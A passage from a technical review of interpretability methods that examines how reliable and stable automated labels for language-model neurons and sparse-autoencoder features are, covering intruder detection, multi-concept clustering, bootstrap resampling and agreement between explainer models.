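Paulo and Belrose did the task themselves for 56 features from SAEs for SmolLM2 135M, a small open model. They were right 65% of the time overall and 78% of the time in the highest deciles. Their accuracy was above 80% on a third of the features and below 30% on one in seven. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy correlated with theirs across features (0.84), although the humans generally found the features easier. In a smaller check on 40 features, the correlation between two human readers was 0.87, but each feature had only three to five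 trials.

Weak activations were harder to recognise. Accuracy was up to 20 percentage points lower in the weakest decile than in the strongest, but still clearly above chance. For the most interpretable features, it stayed above 75% in every decile. Weak activations are therefore not just noise, and a label that ignores them misses something recognisable.

Paulo and Belrose then tested whether strong and weak activations have the same meaning. All five excerpts now activated the feature, but one came from a different decile of activation strength. If a feature responded to a single concept that was either present or absent, the deciles should look alike and accuracy should stay near chance, which is 20%. When four excerpts came from the strongest decile and one from the weakest, Llama 3.1 70b found the odd one 51% of the time. When four came from a weak decile and one from a strong one, accuracy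 never rose above chance and fell to about 13% in some cases.

If a feature tracked the degree of something, such as how angry a text is, spotting a strong example among weak ones should have been about as easy as spotting a weak one among strong ones. The asymmetry suggests that the strongest examples often share a specific pattern, while the weaker ones are more varied. A strong example would then be hard to spot among weak ones because they have no common pattern to contrast with it. This fits how the label for the "buffer" feature changed with the range of examples, though these SAEs came from a much smaller model.

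Example embedding scoring, a version of the test that needs less compute, measures whether a new activating excerpt is closer in meaning to other activating excerpts than to non-activating ones. It used an embedding model with only 22 million parameters, and its scores correlated less well with human intruder detection, at 0.48. The embedding model probably doesn't give the marked tokens more weight than the rest of the excerpt.

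Human intruder detection had a correlation of 0.69 with fuzzing but only 0.50 with detection. This may be because intruder detection and fuzzing both mark tokens, so a reader can sometimes succeed by noticing that one excerpt has oddly placed marks. Since neither correlation is perfect, some features could be easy to recognise but have bad labels.

Intruder detection avoids disagreements over wording, but it can't show that a feature has one meaning. A feature might fire strongly on legal clauses and weakly on recipes. An intruder would be obvious among four legal clauses or four recipes, so the feature would score well in both deciles even though neither "legal clauses" nor "recipes" describes it fully. If both topics appeared in the same decile, an unrelated sentence would be much harder to spot among two clauses and two recipes, and the score would fall.

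## Labels for units that respond to several concepts

A feature that fires on both legal clauses and recipes has two correct labels, but most labelling procedures return only one. Whether that label mentions recipes depends first on whether the explainer is given any examples of them.

### How a sample can miss a concept

Suppose 80% of a unit's activating excerpts are legal clauses, 20% are recipes, and the explainer receives five excerpts chosen at random. The chance that all five are legal clauses is

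0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33

so a third of all draws contain no recipe. Two independent draws disagree about whether recipes appear when one includes a recipe and the other doesn't, which has a probability of

2 × 0.33 × 0.67 ≈ 0.44

Two researchers using the same corpus, prompt and explainer would therefore get labels that name different concepts 44% of the time, even if the explainer named every concept in the examples it was given.

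Larger samples reduce this problem quickly. With 20 excerpts, the chance of missing the recipes is about 1%. Rarer concepts need far larger samples. A concept that accounts for 2% of the firings would be absent from 45% of samples of 40 excerpts.

The calculation assumes that each excerpt is drawn independently. This is roughly true when excerpts are sampled at random from a large pool, but not when several come from the same cookbook. The assumption fails completely when the explainer receives only the strongest examples. If those are all legal clauses, the labels will agree perfectly but all omit recipes. If recipes cause the strongest activations, every label may be "recipes" and omit 80% of what the unit responds to.

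Random sampling from the strongest tenth has a milder form of the same problem. If 99% of those excerpts were legal clauses, a draw of five would include no recipes 95% of the time. Two draws would disagree only 9% of the time, so the labels would be more consistent than before but less complete.

A detection score might not reveal the omission. A scorer that applied "legal clauses" perfectly would accept 80% of the activating excerpts and reject all the non-activating ones, for a balanced accuracy of 0.90.

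SAE features can have this problem too. Zhang and Wang gave a model a feature's label and asked it to rank three excerpts by the feature's activation (low, medium or high). Across more than 600 SAEs, the model was right 61.8% of the time for the quarter of features with the largest average share of total activation, and 64.1% of the time for the rest. Guessing would be right one time in six. The gap is small, and patterns that are hard to describe could cause it as easily as features that respond to a second concept. But it suggests that the most heavily used features are no easier to label than the others.

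### One label per cluster

In *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025) sorted a unit's activating texts into groups before labelling them. They ran a model on excerpts of up to 512 tokens from C4, a large collection of web text, and averaged the unit's activation over each excerpt. They then took 1,000 excerpts spaced evenly across the top 1% of these averages. If a fifth of these excerpts were recipes, there would be about 200 recipes, easily enough to form a group.

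An embedding model turned each excerpt into a vector, and the k-means algorithm sorted the vectors into five clusters. K-means assigns each vector to the nearest of k centres, moves each centre to the average of its vectors, and repeats until the clusters stop changing. For each cluster, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote a label from the 20 excerpts with the highest average activations.

The *polysemanticity score* measures how similar the five labels are. If s₁ to s₅ are the labels' vectors, the score is the average of

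cos(sᵢ, sⱼ) = (sᵢ · sⱼ) / (|sᵢ| × |sⱼ|)

over all ten pairs. Despite the name, a low score means that the unit is more polysemantic. The paper states the direction both ways, but only this reading fits the formula.

The *description score* tests each label separately. Gemini writes ten texts that include the labelled concept, and the researchers compare the unit's average activation on each with its average activation on 1,000 control texts. They report two numbers. AUC is another name for AUROC, here the share of the 10,000 pairs in which the concept text has a higher activation than the control text. MAD measures the size of the difference:

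MAD = (mean for concept texts − mean for control texts) / standard deviation for control texts

An irrelevant label should get an AUC of 0.5 on average. If the control texts had a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.1, and the concept texts had a mean of 0.5, the MAD would be 3.

Kopf and colleagues illustrate the method with neuron 3815 in layer 47 of GPT-2 XL, which OpenAI had listed as "possibly monosemantic". Its new labels included:

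- "Quantities, specifically numbers, and time periods"
- "Personal experiences or opinions"
- "Indefinite articles before contextual nouns"

Kopf and colleagues conclude that the neuron responds to a very diverse set of concepts. The labels may not describe separate concepts, though, because one describes a type of word and another a type of subject. "I spent a week with an old friend" fits all three labels. If the neuron fires mainly on "a" and "an", the other labels could just describe passages in which those words are common. Testing the neuron on personal stories written without articles or numbers would help check this.

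### Five labels against one

The table compares AUC for about 60 units per model. The single labels for GPT-2 XL come from OpenAI. The single labels for the other models come from Gur-Arieh and colleagues, who gave the explainer both activating texts and output evidence.

| Units | Single label | Average of five labels | Best of five labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL neurons | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.85 |
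| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct neurons | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.71 |
| GPT-2 Small SAE features | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Gemma 2 SAE features | 0.58 | 0.43 | 0.54 |

Kopf and colleagues emphasize the last column, but, as with best-of-k selection, the best of five labels has an advantage over a single label even if all five are irrelevant. When they randomly reassigned labels among the GPT-2 XL neurons as a check, the average AUC was 0.52, but the best of five averaged 0.65. The best of five labels written for other neurons therefore scored about as well as the one label OpenAI had written for the right neuron.

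The gap between 0.85 and 0.65 is still good evidence that some of the new labels describe their neurons. Comparing the average of the five labels with OpenAI's labels is fairer, and the two methods are almost equal for GPT-2 XL on that measure. Five labels could still be better than one if they describe different parts of the neuron's behaviour. For SAE features, the best of five did no better than a single label.

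Randomly reassigned labels may do well partly because many labels are broad. Some labels for GPT-2 XL neurons are as general as "Personal updates" and "Products or services with details or instructions". *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) argues that an adequate label may not identify a single feature, because it could describe many others equally well.

The comparison also doesn't test whether five labels together explain more of a unit's firing than one does. A better test would predict that the unit fires whenever any label on the list fits. For the unit with two concepts, adding "recipes" to "legal clauses" would raise recall from 0.8 to 1. Adding "personal updates" would leave recall unchanged and lower precision, so a long list would no longer automatically score better.

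The human evaluation involved only six units and one rater, who was one of the paper's co-authors. The co-author saw each unit's clusters without the model's labels, wrote a label for each cluster, and rated how varied the clusters were. The paper reports a high correlation between these ratings and the polysemanticity score. For one unit, the co-author wrote "time measurements" where Gemini had written "units of time". For another, the co-author's labels included "separation" and "encryption", while Gemini's included "recollection" and "personal experiences". Because the co-author was given the clusters, the exercise tested how well Gemini named them but not whether they were the right clusters.

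Labelling took about nine minutes per unit on one GPU. At that rate, labelling all the neurons in GPT-2 XL would take more than five years.

### Splitting explanations into separate conditions

*NeuronScope* groups statements about a neuron instead of the texts that activate it. GPT-4o first reads excerpts that strongly activate the neuron and writes several explanations, with instructions to keep every plausible trigger. It then splits the explanations into sentences that each state one condition, such as "this neuron activates when it encounters the symbol '#'".

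An embedding model turns the conditions into vectors, and the HDBSCAN algorithm finds dense groups among them. Unlike k-means, HDBSCAN doesn't require the number of clusters in advance and can leave isolated points out. The condition nearest the centre of each group becomes a draft label.

GPT-4o then revises each draft for up to five rounds, writing eight new versions per round. A model trained for the task scores every version by simulation, and the highest-scoring version is selected in each round. GPT-4o receives the earlier versions and their scores before it writes again.

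The researchers tested four layers in each of three models, using chatbot conversations and web pages. They labelled the 200 neurons that fired most often in each layer, and these may well have more triggers than a typical neuron. The table gives averages over the four layers.

| Model | Concepts per neuron | Score before revision | Score after revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.9 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
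| Gemma-2-2B | 2.4 | 0.53 | 0.61 |
| Qwen3-4B | 2.3 | 0.47 | 0.57 |

Revision raised the score in every layer, by 0.05 to 0.10. The main baseline is the same system without revision and uses the same number of concepts, so the result supports revising labels but is not evidence for giving each neuron several of them.

Some of the gain may also come from selection, since each label is the best-scoring of up to 40 new versions. The paper doesn't describe a separate set of texts for the final scores.

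Neuron 8893 in Llama's fifth layer is a worked example of how errors can arise between the first explanations and the final list. GPT-4o's first explanation was that the neuron activates strongly on words such as "Calculate" and "Compute". Two of the 16 separate conditions repeat this, but none of the six final labels mentions calculation. Three of the six are about the "#" symbol or the start of a comment in code, so the neuron probably has fewer than six distinct triggers.

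One of those three labels also covers code with oddly placed or empty double curly brackets. In the paper's other examples, those brackets show the explainer which tokens activate the unit. GPT-4o almost certainly treated this highlighting as part of the text, and the revision step refined the wording of the label without removing the error.

The paper compares its labels with the method of Choi and colleagues only through examples. One neuron's single label describes the names of certain American cities, often near a mention of a university, and lists Corvallis, Auburn and Rolla among them. The three new labels for the neuron describe:

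- the token "Rolla"
- towns linked to notable institutions or events
- any town or city in the world

The third label includes the second and, apart from other uses of the word, the first, so the three labels don't describe three separate concepts. They also lead to conflicting predictions. If the neuron fires on any city, it should fire on "Paris" in a sentence about the weather, but the other two labels give no reason to expect that. The single label is arguably more useful because it shows how the examples are related.

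### Writing new texts to test each hypothesis

*SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses experiments to choose between possible labels. GPT-5 reads the ten strongest excerpts for an SAE feature and proposes several hypotheses, including at least one about what should not activate it. It writes a test sentence for each hypothesis, and the system measures the feature's response. GPT-5 can then accept, reject or revise the hypothesis, or try another sentence. Finally, it combines the accepted hypotheses into one description, which may list several triggers.

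Neuronpedia described one feature in Qwen3-4B as responding to English contractions with "n't". GPT-5 tested "won't" and "don't", found that neither activated the feature, and so narrowed the description to the ending of "can't".

Testing can also prevent one concept from being split unnecessarily into several labels. A feature in Gemma 2 2B fired on code that locks shared data, whether in Python, C++ or Java, but not on "He turned the lock on the door." Clustering by topic or programming language might have produced three labels for this feature, but the tests support a single label.

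Some features seemed to have more than one trigger. One responded to the word "amnesty" and also to "Darmstadt", "hamstring" and "Armstrong", but not to "Amsterdam" or "hamster". Grouping texts by subject would probably not reveal the spelling pattern that links the other three triggers.

Han and colleagues had GPT-5 write both their descriptions and the single-pass labels, and compared the two on 120 features, ten from each of four layers in three models. They measured generative accuracy as the share of texts written from a description whose peak activation is more than half the highest value among the original ten excerpts. They measured predictive accuracy with a simulation score.

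Average generative accuracy across the 12 layers rose from 0.30 to 0.59, and average predictive accuracy from 0.64 to 0.71. Generative accuracy improved in every layer, and predictive accuracy in all but one, where it was unchanged. With only ten features per layer, though, a large change in one feature could move a layer's average considerably.

The larger gain is in generative accuracy, the measure that most resembles the labelling procedure, in which GPT-5 writes texts and receives feedback on whether they activate the feature. Generative accuracy also doesn't penalize omissions, so a description of only one of a feature's two triggers could score a perfect 1.

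The smaller gain in predictive accuracy is therefore better evidence that the descriptions improved. It doesn't show how much of the improvement came from listing several triggers, because the procedure also makes each trigger more precise. Comparing the full descriptions with versions cut down to their best single trigger would separate the two effects.

### How many concepts to count

The number of concepts a method finds depends partly on its settings. K-means always returns the number of clusters requested, so Kopf and colleagues give every unit five labels, even if it responds to only one concept. They argue that this does little harm because redundant labels will be similar and the polysemanticity score will reflect that similarity.

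The score also depends on how the clusters divide a unit's concepts. Suppose the similarity is 0.9 between two labels about legal clauses or two labels about recipes, but 0.3 between a label about clauses and a label about recipes.

| Clusters requested | Labels about clauses | Labels about recipes | Polysemanticity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0.66 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 0.54 |

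The unit responds to the same things in all three rows, but its score more than doubles from the first row to the second. It is reasonable to compare units by this score only if the clustering tends to divide them in similar ways. Kopf and colleagues leave the effect of changing the number of clusters to future work.

HDBSCAN determines the number of clusters automatically, but the minimum cluster size has to be set. *NeuronScope* sets it to two, so two similar sentences from GPT-4o can be enough to create a concept. An explainer that writes more sentences could therefore find more concepts in the same neuron. The paper acknowledges that its results may depend on the quality and variety of the activating texts, but it doesn't report how the number of concepts changes with the minimum cluster size.

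Han and colleagues tested how the number of starting hypotheses affected predictive accuracy, which was 0.648 with five, 0.664 with ten and 0.667 with 15. They found that the extra hypotheses were often redundant. They describe ten as the default but list four for their main experiment, so it is unclear which number produced the main results.

Another way to choose the number of clusters is to measure how well separated they are. Gupta and Kumar (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, did this for an image model. They tried two to five clusters for each unit and kept the number with the highest average silhouette:

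silhouette = (b − a) / max(a, b)

Here, a is an example's average distance to the rest of its cluster, and b is its average distance to the nearest other cluster. If a is 0.2 and b is 0.5, the silhouette is 0.6.

Since even random data can form loose clusters, they also tried to measure what chance would produce. For the silhouette, they rotated all the vectors together and clustered them again. This can't work as a baseline, because rotation leaves every distance unchanged, so any real clusters survive. Their check against image categories is sounder. They shuffled the cluster assignments and measured how often the clusters would match the categories by chance.

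Even well-separated clusters can reflect themes of the corpus rather than concepts the unit responds to. For example, a neuron that fires on the word "the" would activate on web excerpts from recipes, sports reports and product descriptions, and k-means would probably sort the excerpts into those groups. Each group would get a sensible label, but none of the labels would explain why the neuron fired.

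The risk is high in Kopf and colleagues' method because it clusters excerpts of up to 512 tokens by overall meaning, while the neuron may respond to only a few words in each. One of their labels for a GPT-2 feature describes conjunctions and prepositions in texts about food preparation, achievements or products. Those topics could easily describe C4 text in general rather than what the feature responds to.

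For Llama, the five labels for one neuron were often about as different from one another as five labels from random neurons. This could mean that individual Llama neurons respond to very different things, but it would also happen if the clusters mostly reflected the topics in C4.

Kopf and colleagues acknowledge that their labels depend on the corpus, but their control experiment doesn't settle whether the themes in those labels come from the corpus. They replaced the activating excerpts with random sentences and shuffled them between clusters, which destroyed any themes. A stronger control would cluster random excerpts by theme and leave the clusters intact. If the resulting labels resembled those from the activating excerpts, the themes would probably come from the corpus.

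A neuron can also seem to respond to several concepts because it fires on a word with several meanings, as when a neuron that fires on every use of "bank" seems to respond to both rivers and finance. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) examined neurons that standard measures flagged as polysemantic, using inputs that contained words with several meanings. In about 57% of the pairs of activating inputs, the two inputs shared a word form and didn't represent genuinely different concepts.

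*DUNE* (2026) clusters a unit's firings by how much each unit in the previous layer contributed to them, rather than by topic. In its example, an image unit responds to dogs, violins and oceans, and its firings should form three clusters because different earlier units detect each of them. If the method worked for language models, a neuron's firings on "the" in recipes and in sports reports should form a single cluster, provided the same earlier units caused them. One concept could still form two clusters if the model had two ways of recognising it.

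## Resampling the inputs to measure a label's stability

Knowing the mix of concepts for the unit that fires on legal clauses and recipes made it possible to calculate how often two draws would lead to different labels. For a real unit, the mix is unknown, so researchers have to estimate this. One way is to resample the inputs, label the unit again each time, and count how often each label comes up. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025) developed this approach in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*. They call a label stable if different probing datasets lead to the same concept.

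The paper tests the method only on image models, and an algorithm picks the labels from a fixed list of concepts by similarity, rather than a language model writing free text. The resampling and counting carry over to text because they only need a procedure that turns a set of inputs into a label, and the paper's definitions also cover SAE features. The error bounds are harder to transfer because they assume a fixed list.

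### Errors in measured similarity

Let f(x) be a unit's response to an input x, and let c(x) be 1 if x contains the concept c and 0 if it doesn't. A similarity measure compares the two. Accuracy, for example, is the share of inputs on which they match, once f has been reduced to 1 (fires) or 0 (doesn't). Given a list of concepts C and a probing dataset D, the label is

ĉ(D) = the concept c in C with the highest sim(f, c; D)

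A label's stability can be expressed as the probability P(c) that a random dataset gives a unit the label c. A perfectly stable unit has one label with P(c) = 1.

The label can change because similarity on a dataset is only an estimate of similarity across all the inputs the dataset represents. For accuracy on n randomly sampled inputs, the following bound holds for every concept on the list at once, with probability at least 1 − δ:

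error ≤ √( ln(2|C| / δ) / (2n) )

With 1,000 concepts, 10,000 inputs and 95% confidence, ln(40,000) is about 10.6, so the error is at most √(10.6 / 20,000), or about 0.023. The chosen concept could be overestimated by that much and the best one underestimated by the same amount, so the chosen concept could be up to 0.046 worse than the best. Using 20,000 concepts would raise the error only to 0.026, but halving the error would take four times as many inputs.

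Precision, recall and IoU use the same formula, but n counts only the relevant inputs. The table assumes that the unit fires on 5% of the 10,000 inputs and that the concept appears in 0.1% of them.

| Measure | Relevant inputs | Number | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | All | 10,000 | 0.023 |
| Precision | Those on which the unit fires | 500 | 0.10 |
| IoU | Those with the concept, a response, or both | 500 or slightly more | 0.10 |
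| Recall | Those with the concept | 10 | 0.73 |

An error of 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1 leaves recall almost unknown, and the bound for AUROC is nearly the same. In simulations with a concept of this frequency, Yan and colleagues also found much larger errors for recall and AUROC than for precision and IoU.

### Why labels for rare concepts change most

Suppose two concepts each appear in ten images, with no overlap, and the unit fires on 90% of all images of the first concept and 70% of all images of the second. In about 7% of datasets, the second concept would have the higher recall by chance, and in another 12% the two would tie. With 1,000 images of each concept, the first would have the higher recall almost every time. A long list of concepts makes the problem worse, because it may contain many rare ones that could each score high by chance.

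Accuracy had the smallest errors in the simulations, but using it wouldn't fix this. Two concepts that each appear in 0.1% of inputs can differ on at most 0.2% of inputs, so their accuracies can differ by at most 0.002, which is less than a tenth of the error bound.

The paper's examples show labels changing as the dataset grows. The researchers labelled neurons in ResNet-50, an image classifier, using 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 50,000 images. One neuron got "signage" twice, "slogan" once and "merchandising" once. Another got "python" twice, "reptiles" once and "sculpture" once. The change between "python" and "reptiles" is much less serious than the change to "sculpture", but both are simply mismatches when only exact matches are counted.

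### Resample, relabel and count

Yan and colleagues use the bootstrap, a standard statistical method that simulates new datasets by resampling an existing one. From a dataset of n inputs, they draw n inputs at random with replacement, so some inputs appear several times and about 37% don't appear. They label the unit on the resampled dataset and repeat the process K times. They estimate P(c) as the share of runs that return concept c.

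To build a *prediction set*, they add concepts in order of frequency until the set accounts for a chosen number of runs. For example, 100 runs on an invented neuron might give these counts:

| Concept | Runs | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| signage | 70 | 70 |
| slogan | 20 | 90 |
| merchandising | 7 | 97 |
| poster | 3 | 100 |

With a threshold of 95 runs, the set contains the first three concepts. Two runs picked at random would agree only about 54% of the time, which is the sum of the squares of each concept's share of the runs.

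The researchers applied this procedure to two ways of labelling neurons in ResNet-50, using 100 resamples and a threshold of 95. NetDissect compares the parts of an image that activate a neuron with regions that people have marked as containing a concept. CLIP-Dissect uses CLIP, a model that matches images with text, to estimate how well each word on a list fits each image.

NetDissect's labels were more concrete and changed less between resamples. CLIP-Dissect's labels were more varied and often abstract, such as "fostering" and "bibliographic". However, CLIP-Dissect sometimes found a concept that NetDissect missed, such as "birding". The researchers suggest that NetDissect is more stable because it uses the location of a concept within the image.

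They then compared the methods on two more image classifiers, ViT-B/16 and ConvNeXt-Base. The table shows how often the most frequent concept came up and, in brackets, the average number of concepts needed to cover 90% of runs.

| Method | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | ConvNeXt-Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| NetDissect | 79.2% (2.08) | 91.3% (1.34) | 27.8% (6.99) |
| CLIP-Dissect | 66.9% (3.11) | 51.2% (5.93) | 53.7% (5.61) |

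NetDissect is the most stable method in the table on one model and the least stable on another. Its use of location therefore can't fully explain how stable its labels are, and a method's stability on one model doesn't reliably predict its stability on another.

A label can also be highly stable because the method has few labels to choose from. *CLIP-Dissect* (2022) notes that NetDissect fails on concepts missing from its dataset. If "birding" isn't among the available labels, every resample might return "bird", and the label would look perfectly stable.

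### How likely the set is to contain the right concept

Yan and colleagues also guarantee that the prediction set contains the right concept, meaning the one with the highest true similarity. They assume that this concept is on the list and that its true similarity exceeds every other concept's by at least some margin Δ.

The guarantee can be derived by counting. Let k(S) be the number of runs that returned a concept in the set S. The other K − k(S) runs returned something outside it. If the right concept is outside S, every run that found it must be among those, so at most K − k(S) runs found it. If each run is wrong with probability p, and the runs are independent, then

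P(right concept in S) ≥ 1 − Σ C(K, i) (1 − p)ⁱ pᴷ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 0 to K − k(S)

where C(K, i) is the number of ways to choose i runs out of K. With K = 100 and k(S) = 95, the right concept is outside the set only if at most five runs found it. Even if each run is wrong 90% of the time, ten runs should find it on average, and the chance that five or fewer do is about 6%. The set therefore contains the right concept about 94% of the time.

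The set could be huge, which makes this less impressive than it sounds. If 10 of 100 runs returned the right concept and the other 90 each returned a different wrong one, the set would need 86 concepts to cover 95 runs.

The paper's December 2025 version gives two different sums for this guarantee, and neither matches the derivation. The sum in the main text is the probability of at most K − k(S) − 1 *wrong* runs. If all 100 runs agreed, it would have no terms, so the guaranteed coverage would be zero. The proof in the appendix ends with the probability of at most K − k(S) − 1 *right* runs, which would give 100% guaranteed coverage to a method that was never right. The argument about runs outside the set is sound, so the error seems to be in the algebra.

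The margin Δ matters more in practice. A run on a fresh dataset picks the right concept whenever all the measurement errors are below Δ/2. For accuracy, this gives

p ≤ 2|C| e^(−nΔ²/2)

With 1,000 concepts and 10,000 inputs, a margin of 0.05 keeps p below 1%. A margin of 0.04 only guarantees that p is below 67%, and a margin of 0.03 guarantees nothing. For two rare concepts that differ in accuracy by 0.002, lowering the bound on p to even 90% would take nearly four million inputs. Real error rates may be much lower than these bounds, but the guarantee is weakest for concepts that are rare or close in meaning, which are also the most likely to be confused.

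### Resamples are not new datasets

The 94% figure assumes independent runs, but all the resamples come from one dataset and share its sampling error. In the example with ten images of each concept, suppose the unit happened to fire on nine images of the wrong concept and seven of the right one. Most resamples would then favour the wrong concept too. In the extreme case where every resample gave the same label as the original dataset, a 90% error rate would mean 10% coverage, however many times the researchers resampled.

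The frequencies still show how sensitive a label is to the particular inputs in the dataset, but they are weaker evidence about new datasets than the formula implies.

A more modest guarantee requires no assumptions about the data. Adrian, Soloff and Willett (2024), in *Stabilizing black-box model selection with the inflated argmax*, found that when several options are nearly tied, the most frequent choice across resamples can still be unstable. They use a rule from Soloff, Barber and Willett (2024), in *Building a stable classifier with the inflated argmax*, that returns every option close enough to the top. When two options lead, the rule returns both if their shares of the runs differ by less than ε/√2, where ε is the tolerance. If ε were 0.05, two concepts with shares of 48% and 46% would both be returned.

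The guarantee is that if someone removed one input at random, the new set would usually share at least one concept with the old one. For 10,000 inputs, 1,000 concepts, ε = 0.05 and resamples of half the dataset without replacement, the sets would fail to overlap at most 4% of the time. This figure assumes an average over all possible resamples. For a finite number of runs, Adrian and colleagues' formula adds another term, which would take nearly a million runs to bring down to 5%. The rule may work well with far fewer runs, but the guarantee doesn't show that it does. The guarantee also doesn't cover whether either set contains the right concept.

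Another option is to skip the voting and use the similarity measurements directly. *Locally minimax optimal confidence sets for the best model* (2025) describes building a set by testing whether each option could be the best and keeping those that the tests don't reject. This would suit accuracy, which is a simple average over inputs.

None of these methods can show how labels would change on a different corpus. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, used NetDissect to label 123 neurons on two image collections, ADE20k and Pascal, and 60 of the neurons got very different labels. Neuron 239 was labeled "pool-table" on one and "horse" on the other. Dogs appear in 0.5% of ADE20k's images and 12% of Pascal's. In resamples of ADE20k's 19,733 images, the share with dogs would usually stay between 0.4% and 0.6%, so no realistic number of resamples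 would produce one that resembles Pascal. Yan and colleagues define stability in terms of different probing datasets, but they test only the variation within one dataset.

Resampling also leaves each input unchanged, so it doesn't test whether altering the inputs would change the label. *Corrupting Neuron Explanations of Deep Visual Features* (2023) reports that adding faint random noise to the images changed the labels of up to 28% of neurons in the deeper layers.

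### Adapting the method to free-text labels

When a language model writes the labels, the method first needs a rule for when two wordings count as the same label. If the rule required an exact match, 100 resamples might produce 100 different paraphrases. The most frequent label would then have a share of 1%, and the prediction set would contain 95 labels for what could be a single concept.

For NetDissect, *Corrupting Neuron Explanations of Deep Visual Features* counted any change of concept as a changed label. For MILAN, which writes descriptions of image neurons, it counted a label as changed only if an automatic similarity score between the old and new wordings was 0.642 or lower. A different cutoff would have given a different rate of change for the same labels.

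A similarity cutoff also doesn't sort labels into clear groups. "Retail" might be similar enough to both "retail and stores" and "retail and products", while those two are too different from each other. The counts would then depend on which label a group started from. Even fixed lists have a mild version of this problem. Ramaswamy and colleagues treat "autobus" and "bus" as the same or similar concepts, although NetDissect lists them separately.

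Researchers could avoid this problem by turning free text back into a fixed list. They could collect, say, 20 labels for a unit, have a scorer decide which of 10,000 excerpts each label fits, and choose the label with the highest similarity in each resample. That would take 200,000 judgements per unit, but all the resamples could reuse them. Researchers could also pool the votes for labels that fit nearly the same excerpts. The error bounds assume that the list was fixed in advance, so they would apply only if the labels came from different texts than the ones used to compare them. This version would measure the stability of the choice between labels, but not of the explainer's writing.

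To measure the stability of the label-writing step as well, researchers would have to rerun the explainer on every resample. The explainer may also word its answer differently when it sees the same examples twice, so they would need repeated runs on identical examples as a control. If the labels varied as much in the control as across resamples, the variation wouldn't be evidence that the choice of examples affected the labels.

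The expense of resampling is a bigger obstacle for language models than for image models. With CLIP-Dissect, 100 resamples added only about 30% to the running time, because the researchers computed the activations once and reused them. A language model that writes labels has to process a new prompt for each resample. At EleutherAI's price of about $200 per million labels, 100 runs per feature would cost about $20,000 for a million features, not including scoring.

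The result would also depend on how the procedure picks examples from each resample. If it removes duplicates and shows the explainer the ten strongest excerpts, those ten would mostly come from the strongest 16 or so in the full corpus, because each original excerpt has a 63% chance of being in a resample. The labels could then agree closely but all omit a second concept, as with the unit for legal clauses and recipes.

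## Several language models labelling the same features

Kim and colleagues varied the explainer, rather than its inputs as in resampling. They had three models from different companies, Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, label all 16,384 features of an SAE for Gemma-2-9b. They measured how closely the three labels for each feature agreed, and built a tool called DECODE that let experts compare the labels with activating examples.

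The three explainers didn't work from the same evidence. Llama received 20 excerpts per feature, five from each quarter of the range of activation strength. The other two sets of labels came from Neuronpedia, which used different inputs. When Llama's label is broader than GPT-4o mini's, as with the "buffer" feature, the reason could be the model or the examples. Agreement between the labels is slightly more impressive because it held despite the different inputs.

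### A consensus score for three labels

To compare the labels, Kim and colleagues split each one into phrases, turned the phrases into vectors and grouped similar ones into clusters. Each phrase has a weight of 1 divided by the number of phrases in its label, so a long label counts no more than a short one. With three explainers, the formulas are

cluster score = (explainers in the cluster − 1) / 2 × total weight of its phrases

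consensus score = sum of the cluster scores / 3

Suppose each explainer writes two phrases, so every phrase has a weight of 0.5.

| Cluster | Explainers | Total weight | Multiplier | Cluster score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal clauses | 3 | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Formal language | 2 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Property sales | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

The cluster scores add up to 2, so the consensus score is 2/3, or 0.67. It would be 1 if every cluster included all three explainers, and 0 if no two explainers shared a cluster.

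The score can fall when one explainer correctly names a concept that the others omit. For the feature that fires on legal clauses and recipes, Llama might name both concepts while the other two name only legal clauses. The shared cluster then has a weight of 0.5 + 1 + 1 = 2.5, and the consensus score is 0.83. If Llama also named only legal clauses, the score would be 1.

The result also depends on how similar two phrases must be to share a cluster. Kim and colleagues write that they chose this cutoff to maximize the average similarity *between* clusters, but separate clusters should differ, so they may have meant similarity within clusters.

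### Three experts check the labels

Three interpretability researchers with one to three years of experience used the tool for about two hours each. They sorted features into five categories. The table shows the number of features in each.

| Category | Meaning | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well explained | The labels fit the examples | 8,403 | 7,567 | 7,319 |
| Noisy activation | The examples share no clear pattern | 7,123 | 7,369 | 7,613 |
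| Missed syntax | The labels omit a pattern of form, such as a prefix | 70 | 1,187 | 820 |
| Missed context | The labels omit a shared topic or tone | 731 | 243 | 590 |
| Incoherent splitting | Two features divide one concept arbitrarily | 57 | 18 | 42 |

Between 45% and 51% of the features were well explained. Most of the rest were noisy, and only 5% to 9% of all features had a recognisable pattern that the explainers had missed. Kim and colleagues conclude that most failures come from the SAE, so retraining it would help more than improving the prompts.

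The experts assigned final categories to only 88, 85 and 106 features by hand. A classifier trained on each expert's choices sorted the rest, so the totals are much less certain than they look. The noisy category may also include features with several clear concepts, or features that are easier to describe by their effect on the output. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that both kinds may need a category of their own.

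The diagnosis also depended on the explainers. The tool's procedure treated low consensus, together with examples that showed no clear pattern, as a sign of noise, and the classifier used consensus as one of its inputs. If the three explainers all missed a feature's subtle pattern and each gave a different label, their disagreement would make the feature look noisier than it was.

The experts' agreement with one another was moderate to substantial. The measure was Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

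κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For example, if two experts agreed on 75% of features and would have agreed on 40% by chance, κ would be 0.35 / 0.60, or 0.58. The actual values ranged from 0.48 to 0.66. The experts differed mainly in how strictly they separated well-explained features from noisy ones. Only 33 features had hand-assigned categories from more than one expert, so κ values based on those features alone would be imprecise.

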